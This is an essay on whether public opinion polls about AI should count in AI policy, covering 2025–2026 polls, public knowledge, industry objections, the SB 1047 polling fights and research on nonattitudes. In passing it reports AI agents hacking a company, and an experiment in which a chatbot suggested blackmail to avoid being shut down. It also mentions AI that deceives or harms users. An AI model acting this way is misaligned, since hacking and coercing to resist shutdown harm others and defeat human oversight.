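# Should public opinion count in AI policy when most people know little about AI?

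## What the polls find and what the dispute is about

Opinion polls are now part of the argument over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Large majorities in the United States and some other countries tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI, and most Americans say they worry about where it is heading. Most people also know little about how AI works or which laws apply to it.

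Some people in the AI industry and in government argue that policy should not follow such answers, because they are uninformed or because campaigners manufactured them. Safety advocates, who want tighter control over the most advanced AI, argue that the polls record what people value, and that people don't need technical training to know what they value.

### Two polls from September 2026

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. They came from a probability-based panel, whose members NORC picks at random instead of accepting volunteers, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% think the pace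 is "about right", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story on the poll. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) say "too fast".

AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

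Quinnipiac University in Connecticut polled 1,202 adults in the same week, from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very", 35% "somewhat"), and 25% were not. Eighty-six percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against it. Offered four statements about what AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

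In total, 77% of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll favored going slower, while 64% in the AP-NORC poll said the current pace is too fast. AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace, whereas Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and offered two slower options. This difference in wording may explain the gap of about 13 points, but both polls suggest that most people would prefer a slower pace.

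Public worry about AI predates the summer of alarming news that came before both polls. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, which Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) counts among the causes of public alarm. But Renbarger's *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* (2026), which reviews 13 polls, cites one that YouGov conducted in December 2025, in which 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could be a "risk to humanity", 39% of them "very concerned". Quinnipiac's figures nine months later were almost the same.

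Neither poll shows how much people would give up for safety. The Quinnipiac question on standards mentions only one drawback, slower development. In the same survey, 69% said that staying ahead of China matters, but as Claims Journal points out, it is unclear how respondents would rank that against safety. In the AP-NORC poll, far more people rated human control near the top than did so for competition with China. This suggests that they might put safety first, but they rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them.

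Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, while the share who were nervous about these products rose to 52%. In the survey behind those figures, Renbarger notes, 64% of Americans were nervous and 38% were excited. In China, 84% were excited.

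### What people know about AI

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its reply by repeatedly predicting which words should come next, using patterns from the text it was trained on. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses a survey by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, that asked Americans what happens when they ask such a tool a question. Only 28% picked the right description. Another 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users of AI did no better, at 27%.

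People know more about how these systems fail. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up. People seem to recognize these faults without understanding how the systems work.

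People did worse on questions closer to the fear of losing control of AI. In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and only a third disagreed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scored its respondents' knowledge and found that just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans. Fewer were right about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. The group has a stake in what counts as a correct answer, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But a person who thinks AI can only follow orders has, if anything, less reason to fear it, so ignorance need not make people more alarmed.

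Awareness of the companies is also uneven. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026), Alvarez, Clark and Halsey showed 2,187 registered voters a list of firms in March 2026. Of these voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. The list included an invented company, Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to know, so bluffing cannot explain much of the result.

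The starkest figures on public awareness of AI law come from Australia. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025. Among the Australians surveyed, 77% said that AI regulation is necessary, and 90% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. At least two thirds therefore said regulation is necessary without knowing whether Australia already had any. The polling firm Forsa found a similar but less stark lack of awareness in an older survey of 1,001 Germans, 72% of whom had never heard of the European Union's main AI statute (The Decoder, *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*).

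In February and March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Calice, Bao and colleagues asked 2,700 adults nine factual questions about AI for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The average respondent got about four right, and 13% got none. Commentators may still cite this result because it came from a proper quiz, but it is too old to show what Americans know in 2026.

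### Not knowing, having no opinion, and not caring

Critics of the polls often fail to distinguish three conditions. The first is ignorance of the facts. A low-information opinion is an answer from someone who knows few of the facts relevant to the question, and which facts are relevant depends on the question. Someone who thinks chatbots consult a database lacks a fact that matters directly for deciding how far to trust a chatbot's medical advice, but much less for deciding whether the government should protect truck drivers' jobs.

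A person can also have no opinion. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 13% of respondents offered no view. The size of this group depends partly on how easy the pollster makes it to give no opinion. In the AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI, the three substantive answers add up to 99%. Good Morning America reports that when the Pew Research Center asked about pace, 63% said too quickly, 19% the right pace and 2% too slowly, which leaves about one person in six who gave none of these answers. The "too fast" share is nearly the same in both polls, so the difference is among the other respondents, some of whom may have no view and say "about right" when no other answer fits.

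The share of people who say they are unsure also depends on the subject of the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a panel survey. In the February and March 2026 wave, 65% of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 1% were not sure. When the same people were asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were not sure. This suggests that nearly everyone has a view on whether there should be more regulation, but a third have none on who should lead it. Part of the gap may come from the format, however, since the published tables do not show whether both questions offered "not sure" as an answer. Some respondents may also have had no opinion beforehand and made up an answer on the spot, which political scientists call a nonattitude.

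Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and for AI it has been low. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. The poll took place before the summer's incidents and the midterm campaign, in which data centres and jobs made AI a more prominent issue, so the issue's salience may well have risen since.

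A person can meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, in the story Fortune carried, that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*. He plainly has an opinion, and his job gives him a reason to care, but neither shows how much he knows about AI.

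### Five things "weight" can mean

To say that public opinion should "count", or "carry weight", can mean at least five different things.

1. It can put an issue on the agenda. Officials then owe the matter their time and some public answer, whatever they go on to decide.
2. It can set goals, meaning what a policy is supposed to achieve: keeping AI under human control, say, or putting safety ahead of speed.
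3. It can choose instruments, the legal and technical devices that serve the goals. Licences, outside audits and a division of labour between Washington and the states are all instruments.
4. It can veto a policy. The public proposes nothing here but refuses something, as when 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.
5. It can serve as evidence that a danger is real. On this reading, the fact that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival is itself a reason to think that survival is at risk.

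The fifth sense differs from the others because it treats respondents' beliefs as evidence about a fact. Those beliefs are evidence only if they depend somehow on what AI can do, and a million people who have read the same headline do not provide a million independent pieces of evidence.

The third has its own problems, as a dispute over state AI laws shows. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, polled 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 and reported that 75% want a single national policy on AI development (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, found that Americans oppose such a block by three to one. A person could consistently give both answers by wanting a national policy and also wanting states to keep their laws. But each group published its result as support for one side of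 the same legislative fight, and a member of Congress who wanted to follow public opinion on the issue would not have known how.

The public seems to want a say, but not necessarily the last word. Calice and colleagues found that 65% of Americans thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. Five years later, Eom and colleagues asked how much of the future debate about AI policy should focus on the science and how much on the public's values. On average, respondents gave 57% to the science and 42% to the public's values.

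A single poll result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This is fairly clear evidence of the public's goals, because the question stated the tradeoff and most people accepted it. It is a much poorer guide to which policies they want. The question didn't specify who would write the standards, which models they would cover or what would happen to a company whose model failed, so people who said yes may have had quite different arrangements in mind. A legislator who wanted to forbid such standards could take the result as a warning, though the issue's salience was so low in June that many of the 86% might never have noticed the vote. The result is almost no evidence that AI is dangerous, because a person can want the brakes on every new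 car tested without believing that any of them are faulty.

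## The industry's arguments for discounting the polls

Opponents of stricter AI rules give several reasons for discounting the polls, and they often don't distinguish between them. One is that wealthy donors manufactured the public's fear, and another is that the fear comes from frightening stories. Some critics also say that pollsters ask loaded questions or that voters don't understand what they would be regulating. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, donors could have paid for an accurate warning, and people who know little about AI could still answer a fair question about it.

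### Whether donors manufactured the fear

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). "Doomer" is a hostile nickname for people who warn that AI could end in catastrophe. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and puts the total at more than $1 billion. By far the largest donor on the map is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.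 Weiss-Blatt concludes that the groups form a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one.

Sacks also pointed out that 83% of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

Others have since made the same charge. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed advocacy group Build American AI, telling the New York Post in 2026 of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". President Trump was vaguer when asked in September 2026 about slowing AI down. He complained of "a lot of negative forces that are bringing it up" but did not mention donors.

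Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that AI has enormous potential and also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, objected that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talk about other risks. He also argued that if some rich people think a risk is serious, that is no reason to think it isn't.

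Some of the donors' money does reach journalists. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes the Tarbell fellowship, which places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute are among its funders. This is probably the best evidence for Sacks's charge, because readers of those outlets may not know who is paying. But it shows only that donors fund coverage, and Sacks's charge also requires that the coverage changed many people's minds.

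Most of the $1 billion was not spent on persuading the public. Weiss-Blatt's figure covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, and the map includes university labs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that donors spent the past decade trying to convince elite institutions, and that the move to YouTube and TikTok is recent. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for two videos that together drew about 3.4 million views. UnHerd reports that companies including Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft also pay influencers to promote their AI products, offering up to $600,000, six times the institute's planned monthly spending on media projects.

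The comparison with China doesn't support Sacks's conclusion either. The figures come from a 2024 Ipsos survey, which *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) presents alongside the results for other countries. The United States was at 39%, Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, so Americans were not unusually gloomy for a rich Western country. The American figure had also risen from 35% in 2022, even as warnings about extinction became front-page news. It rose more in Canada (eight points) and France (ten), and donors' money might have held Americans back, but that effect would be much smaller than the 44-point gap with China that Sacks wanted to explain. It also isn't obvious why the Chinese figure should be the one that people would reach if nobody tried to influence them.

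The gap has other explanations. Ipsos (2025) suggests that the most enthusiastic countries are those where people expect AI to help the economy. In the 2024 survey, 72% of Chinese respondents expected this, against less than a quarter of Americans. The explanation is a little circular, since expecting AI to bring economic benefits is already a form of optimism about it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies, including China, India, Nigeria and Egypt, trust AI more than people in advanced economies do, even after allowing for age and education. Americans also trust their government less to regulate AI responsibly than any other public in the survey that Stanford HAI reports (31%, against an average of 54% across countries).

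Adelstein seems to be right about what people fear most, too. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors had manufactured the fear, their own chief concern would presumably rank first. Still, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were concerned about human survival. The campaigns may well have helped spread that worry without causing the broader distrust.

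Even if a donor did cause someone's fear, that alone would not discredit it. A smoker who first heard about lung cancer from a charity's advertisement still learned something true. What matters is whether the messages would have been just as alarming if the danger were small, and here the critics have a point. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of content creators about his video on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and it then drew 10 million views. Creators who choose titles this way are selecting for fear, even when each title has some basis in the research, so viewers' alarm is poor evidence about how dangerous AI is. But that is no reason to deny them a say in what government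 should protect them from, because people pick up most of their political views, including enthusiasm for AI, from somebody who wanted them to have those views.

### Frightening stories and the people who tell them

The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* quotes a January 2026 podcast interview in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative, end-of-the-world narrative, science fiction narrative". Huang thinks these critics want regulation that will slow the industry and are scaring off investment that would make AI better. Nvidia sells the chips that AI data centres run on, so a slowdown would cost it a lot of money.

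Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley make this argument more fully in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). Thierer and Barkley work for think tanks that favour light regulation. All three accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics make levelheaded arguments. But they object to "fear appeals" and "threat inflation", which in their view crowd out reasoned debate. They say a New York Times columnist's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 set off a contest among headline writers, which peaked that June when Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

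Even if the stories all happened as the critics describe, the polls could still deserve attention. To discount the answers, critics must also show that the stories are false or badly exaggerated, which they tend to assume, and that people would answer differently without them. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses a documentary of false balance for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down advanced AI development. The accusation holds only if the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

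In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested rival messages about AI in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Respondents read statements by well-known people without learning who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. So lack of exposure is not the only reason the industry's message fails. However, the comparison was uneven, because the Pope's appeal for moral care is much harder to disagree with than Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing our civilization has made. A more modest pro-AI statement by Sam Altman of OpenAI, about faster scientific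 progress, did better, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.

Some of the worry is about jobs rather than science-fiction scenarios. In the same survey, 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and this worry was more common among voters without a college degree.

Many of the frightening stories come from people who sell AI, which is another problem for Huang's argument. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* collects examples from early 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could wipe out huge swaths of white-collar jobs, and Alex Karp of Palantir predicted extreme disruption to society. Sacks, who had blamed the donors only a few months earlier, said of these executives, "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public." *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by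 September, leaders of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

Huang is not being inconsistent, since he never issued the warnings, but their origin in the industry affects how the public should judge them. Axios points out that making AI sound immensely powerful helps companies raise money, and quotes Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, who described the gloomy talk as partly fundraising and partly executives justifying their existence. Paul Keary, head of the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say their concern is genuine. If those executives are sincere, the public got its fears from some of the people best placed to know. If Dowling is right, the industry misled the public, which is not a good reason to give the industry more say.

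### Loaded questions

The complaint about wording is easier to check, because pollsters publish their questions. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for growth through new technology, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* points out that the survey's last slide shows it was meant to find the messages about AI that most increase support for Democrats.

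ITIF's examples damage the credibility of Blue Rose's polling. One question made respondents choose between helping American workers, even at the expense of tech companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs". Neither option fit the view that new technology eventually helps workers. Another question described an economy "already rigged for the elite", and Blue Rose reported 64% agreement. The researchers also measured how far an advertisement moved people towards Democratic candidates. The advertisement claimed that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which ITIF says has no credible basis. A campaign may find that measurement useful, but a legislator cannot learn from it what people thought before they saw the advertisement.

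ITIF is less convincing when it accuses Blue Rose of leading with the wrong number. Blue Rose's report emphasized the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful" and gave much less prominence to a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. A person can be hopeful about AI in general and still not want a superintelligent one, so the results don't conflict, though a fair report would have shown both clearly. ITIF also concedes, in disagreement with Sacks, that "none of this means the underlying public anxieties about AI are manufactured." It says that economic insecurity is real and that worries about losing work to technology deserve serious attention.

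Majorities in five national polls from 2026 said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, so the finding does not depend on a single survey. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the polls and gives their exact questions. The shares ranged from 55% for CBS News to 77% for Quinnipiac. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, found 59% in January.

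The CBS and Quinnipiac polls can be compared because both asked in the second half of September what AI companies should do. Both of Quinnipiac's slower options ended with the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for going slower and makes the delay sound temporary. Its options to keep the current pace or speed up gave no reason, and neither did any of CBS's options, which were to stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up. The safety phrase may account for much of the 22-point difference, though the two polls also differed in other ways. Even with CBS's plainer wording, a majority of adults wanted a slower pace, but only 41% of Republicans did. In the AP-NORC, Fox and Economist/YouGov polls, which asked whether AI was moving too fast, a majority of Republicans said it was. The claim that most Americans want AI to slow down holds under either wording,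 so it is much better supported than the claim that most Republicans do.

Toscano and Stone faced the opposite accusation. Their institute has a side in the fight over state AI laws, but they say they tried to word every question neutrally. Several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry, and one called it "clearly biased pro-AI". Toscano and Stone cite these comments as evidence that they did not tilt the survey against AI companies. The evidence is fairly weak, since someone who hates AI may see bias in any question that suggests it could be useful, and the researchers did not formally code the comments. They also report that 71% of voters hold a negative view of AI's effect on society. That figure combines the 36% who called AI "a big threat" with the 35% who picked "concerning", though a person can find AI concerning and still be glad to have it.

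Their questions about penalties are more informative. About 70% of voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide or gave instructions to a terrorist. Support fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and to 43% for wrong study help. People who would agree to anything that hurt AI companies would not have made those distinctions.

### Six polls on one California bill

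Poll wording matters most when the subject is a particular law. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model. According to The American Prospect, that was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, its supporters and opponents both produced polls to show that voters agreed with them.

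The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 77% of 800 likely voters supported the bill in May. Respondents read that companies would have to test for risks such as attacks on the power grid or biological weapons and add "reasonable safeguards". They read nothing about costs or arguments against the bill.

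In August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reports that 46% of 1,005 likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. Before answering, the voters read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They also read that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that it might drive companies out of the state. They were given no argument for the bill. The Chamber said the question came directly from the bill's text. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the poll "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring", which seems about right given the $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s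 AI safety bill* (2024) reports that opponents misdescribed the bill throughout the debate, including the range of developers it covered.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, ran three polls that summer. The July question gave both sides' arguments, including the opponents' charge of "fear mongering" (AIPI, 2024). Support for the bill was 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. Critics still distrusted the wording, so AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

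| Poll (2024) | Who was behind it | What respondents read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Lobbying arm of a co-sponsor | Catastrophes that testing might prevent; no opposing case | 77% support |
| AIPI, July and August (three polls) | A group that campaigns for regulation | July question: arguments from both sides | 59%, 65%, 70% support |
| Rosenblatt, August | Promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | Fines on small startups, lost jobs; no supporting case | 28% support, 46% oppose |
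| AIPI with Ball, September | A supporter and an opponent of the bill | Arguments that both had agreed on | 62% support, 25% oppose |

Support for the same bill ranged from 28% to 77% across six polls. That range doesn't prove the answers are worthless, because a voter could reasonably want safety tests for dangerous systems and also not want bureaucrats to bankrupt small startups. Few respondents can have read the bill, so each poll measured reactions to the pollster's summary. The September poll is the best guide of the six because an opponent of the bill helped write its summary.

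The poll still has weaknesses. AIPI says its purpose includes shaping public opinion as well as gauging it, and pressing lawmakers to act. Respondents came from online panels and read the supporters' case last, just before answering. The lead also shrank as respondents considered more of the dispute. Supporters led by 54% to 28% when the pollsters asked which side's arguments people agreed with more, and by 48% to 33% when the pollsters named prominent figures on each side. Because these were different questions, the smaller lead does not show that individuals changed their minds, but it does suggest that a real campaign, with famous people on both sides, would have been closer than the headline figure implied.

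The polls also disagreed about who should regulate. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave it to the federal government. The mention of an inactive Congress may alone explain the reversal. The objection to loaded wording is therefore strongest when a poll is meant to settle the details of a law, and here it applies more strongly to the industry's own poll than to AIPI's.

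### Whether voters understand what they would regulate

It is hard to find anyone in the industry who says outright that the public knows too little to have a say. Huang objects to the stories people hear and Sacks objects to who pays for them, but neither claims in those remarks that ignorant voters should not count. ITIF's complaint is about the question on superintelligent AI, which it dismisses as a "science-fiction hypothetical". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues come closest when they write that claims of human extinction are probably having "distorting effects on public understanding" and on government regulation. They blame the people who make the claims, and address their advice to policymakers, the media and civil society. A reader could go further and conclude that policymakers should ignore what the public wants, but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do not say so in that passage.

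The argument is still worth testing, because many people probably hold it privately. Its first premise, that most people know little about AI and the laws that apply to it, is true. Its second is that knowing the missing facts would change their answers. This is plausible for SB 1047. A voter who believed the bill would fine small startups had good reason to oppose it, and might well have changed their mind on learning about the $100 million threshold. There is no obvious fact that would similarly change people's answers about whether AI should stay under human control. Whether people become less afraid of AI as they learn more about it is a separate question that evidence can settle.

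Anyone who discounts people's worries about AI because they know little about it also has to discount uninformed opinions that favor the industry, including optimism about AI. The Chamber of Commerce promoted the opinions of voters who had just read a misleading account of the bill, and Sacks treated Chinese optimism as a sign of a healthy debate without asking how much Chinese respondents know about AI.

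Discounting opinions for lack of knowledge might even disqualify some of the people who would decide in the public's place. Capstick describes a survey of about 1,000 local policymakers in the United States, carried out in two waves in 2022 and 2023. Only 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% said they did not. Members of Congress have more staff and can call expert witnesses, and officials may have learned much since 2023. But 74% of the local policymakers in the second wave already agreed that government should regulate AI, so they had reached much the same view as the public even though many of them felt they did not know enough.

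## Whether people who know little hold opinions at all

Sacks and Huang both accept that Americans are worried about AI, but blame other people for worrying them. Political scientists have a more basic objection to polls on unfamiliar subjects, which predates polling about AI. Many of the answers may be nonattitudes, made up on the spot, in which case a government would have no real public opinion to follow.

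### Coin-tossers in the electorate

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on the policies they are asked about. He used a panel study in which interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

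Some of the others may have changed their minds. But changes of mind add up over time, so answers from four years apart should agree less than answers from two years apart. In Converse's data they agreed about equally well.

Converse therefore proposed that, on any given question, some people have a fixed view and repeat it every time, while the rest have no view and answer at random. Random answers are no more alike after two years than after four, which would explain the data. If a share *s* of people have fixed views and the others toss a coin, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For that to equal 13 in 20, or 0.65, *s* must be 0.3. By this rough calculation, 30% of people would have a real opinion on a typical question and 70% would be guessing.

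This model fitted the answers almost perfectly on one question, which was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real view on it. The model fitted the answers to other questions less well, and Converse acknowledged that a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

Answers were also steadier on job guarantees and racial discrimination than on foreign aid, which was more remote from people's lives. People who had brought up a subject without prompting gave much steadier answers about it. So even on Converse's account, a truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks probably has a real opinion about them, however little he knows about AI. His answer on whether Washington or the states should regulate AI is more likely to be random.

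### Vague questions and mixed feelings

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data and blamed vague questions for the unsteady answers. Someone with a settled view can still answer a vague question in different ways. For example, a person might consistently dislike chatbots in schools and welcome AI in hospitals. If a pollster asks whether AI is developing too fast, this person might reasonably say "too fast" in one interview and "about right" in the next.

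By interviewing the same people three times, two years apart, a researcher can separate vagueness from real changes of mind. The correlation between two sets of answers is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In a simplified version of the calculation, vagueness multiplies this correlation by a factor *r*, however much time passes between interviews, and real change multiplies it by a factor *c* for every two years. The correlation is then *rc* over two years and *rc*² over four. If both are 0.4, *c* must be 1 and *r* must be 0.4, so underlying opinions did not change and vagueness accounts for all the instability.

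Achen estimated that vague questions explained nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. Respondents also differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which counts against blaming the instability on ignorance. Achen noted that Converse had to revise the questions for members of Congress because the simple wording made them so hard to answer.

The calculation can't settle the dispute, though, because people who answer at random and people puzzled by a vague question would both give answers that agree as well after four years as after two. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, add that "measurement error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in people's answers, and that researchers know very little about what it consists of.

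Zaller and Feldman reject Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a respondent has either one attitude on an issue or none. They argue that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues. People answer survey questions from the reasons that come to mind, and the questionnaire and recent news affect which ones do. One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. Sartori thought that the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. He could give different answers on different days without guessing.

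A Cold War experiment shows how much people's answers can depend on the reasons that come to mind. When pollsters asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, 37% said yes. Among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most of them favoured, 73% said yes to communist reporters. The question about American reporters presumably made people think about fairness. People answering at random would not have shifted in the same direction like this, so many respondents must have had some relevant belief that the question brought to mind. Zaller and Feldman note that such effects also occur among sophisticated respondents.

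For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing when they answered. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among those who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

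Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The survey can't show that, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to think about its effects on society. But it suggests that many people have reasons for both optimism and worry. If so, a poll on AI gives evidence of which reasons come to mind most readily, and those can change with the question or the week's news.

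### Opinions that polls may miss

People who give shallow answers today may also form a strong opinion later. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for the opinion a public would come to hold if an issue became pressing. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment to Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as if it existed. Zaller thinks Kennedy was quite possibly right, and says his own 1992 book underrated opinions that leaders cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to express to a pollster.

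Latent opinion may deserve weight because governments make decisions about AI before most people have thought about it, and people will have to live with those decisions. Someone who can't say what a safety audit is may still form firm views about AI after losing a job to it. By then it may be too late to undo the policy, even though officials could have foreseen many of the complaints.

Jain found some signs of how opinion on AI might develop. In the poll from May and June 2026, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has already made the most difference. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had ended it.

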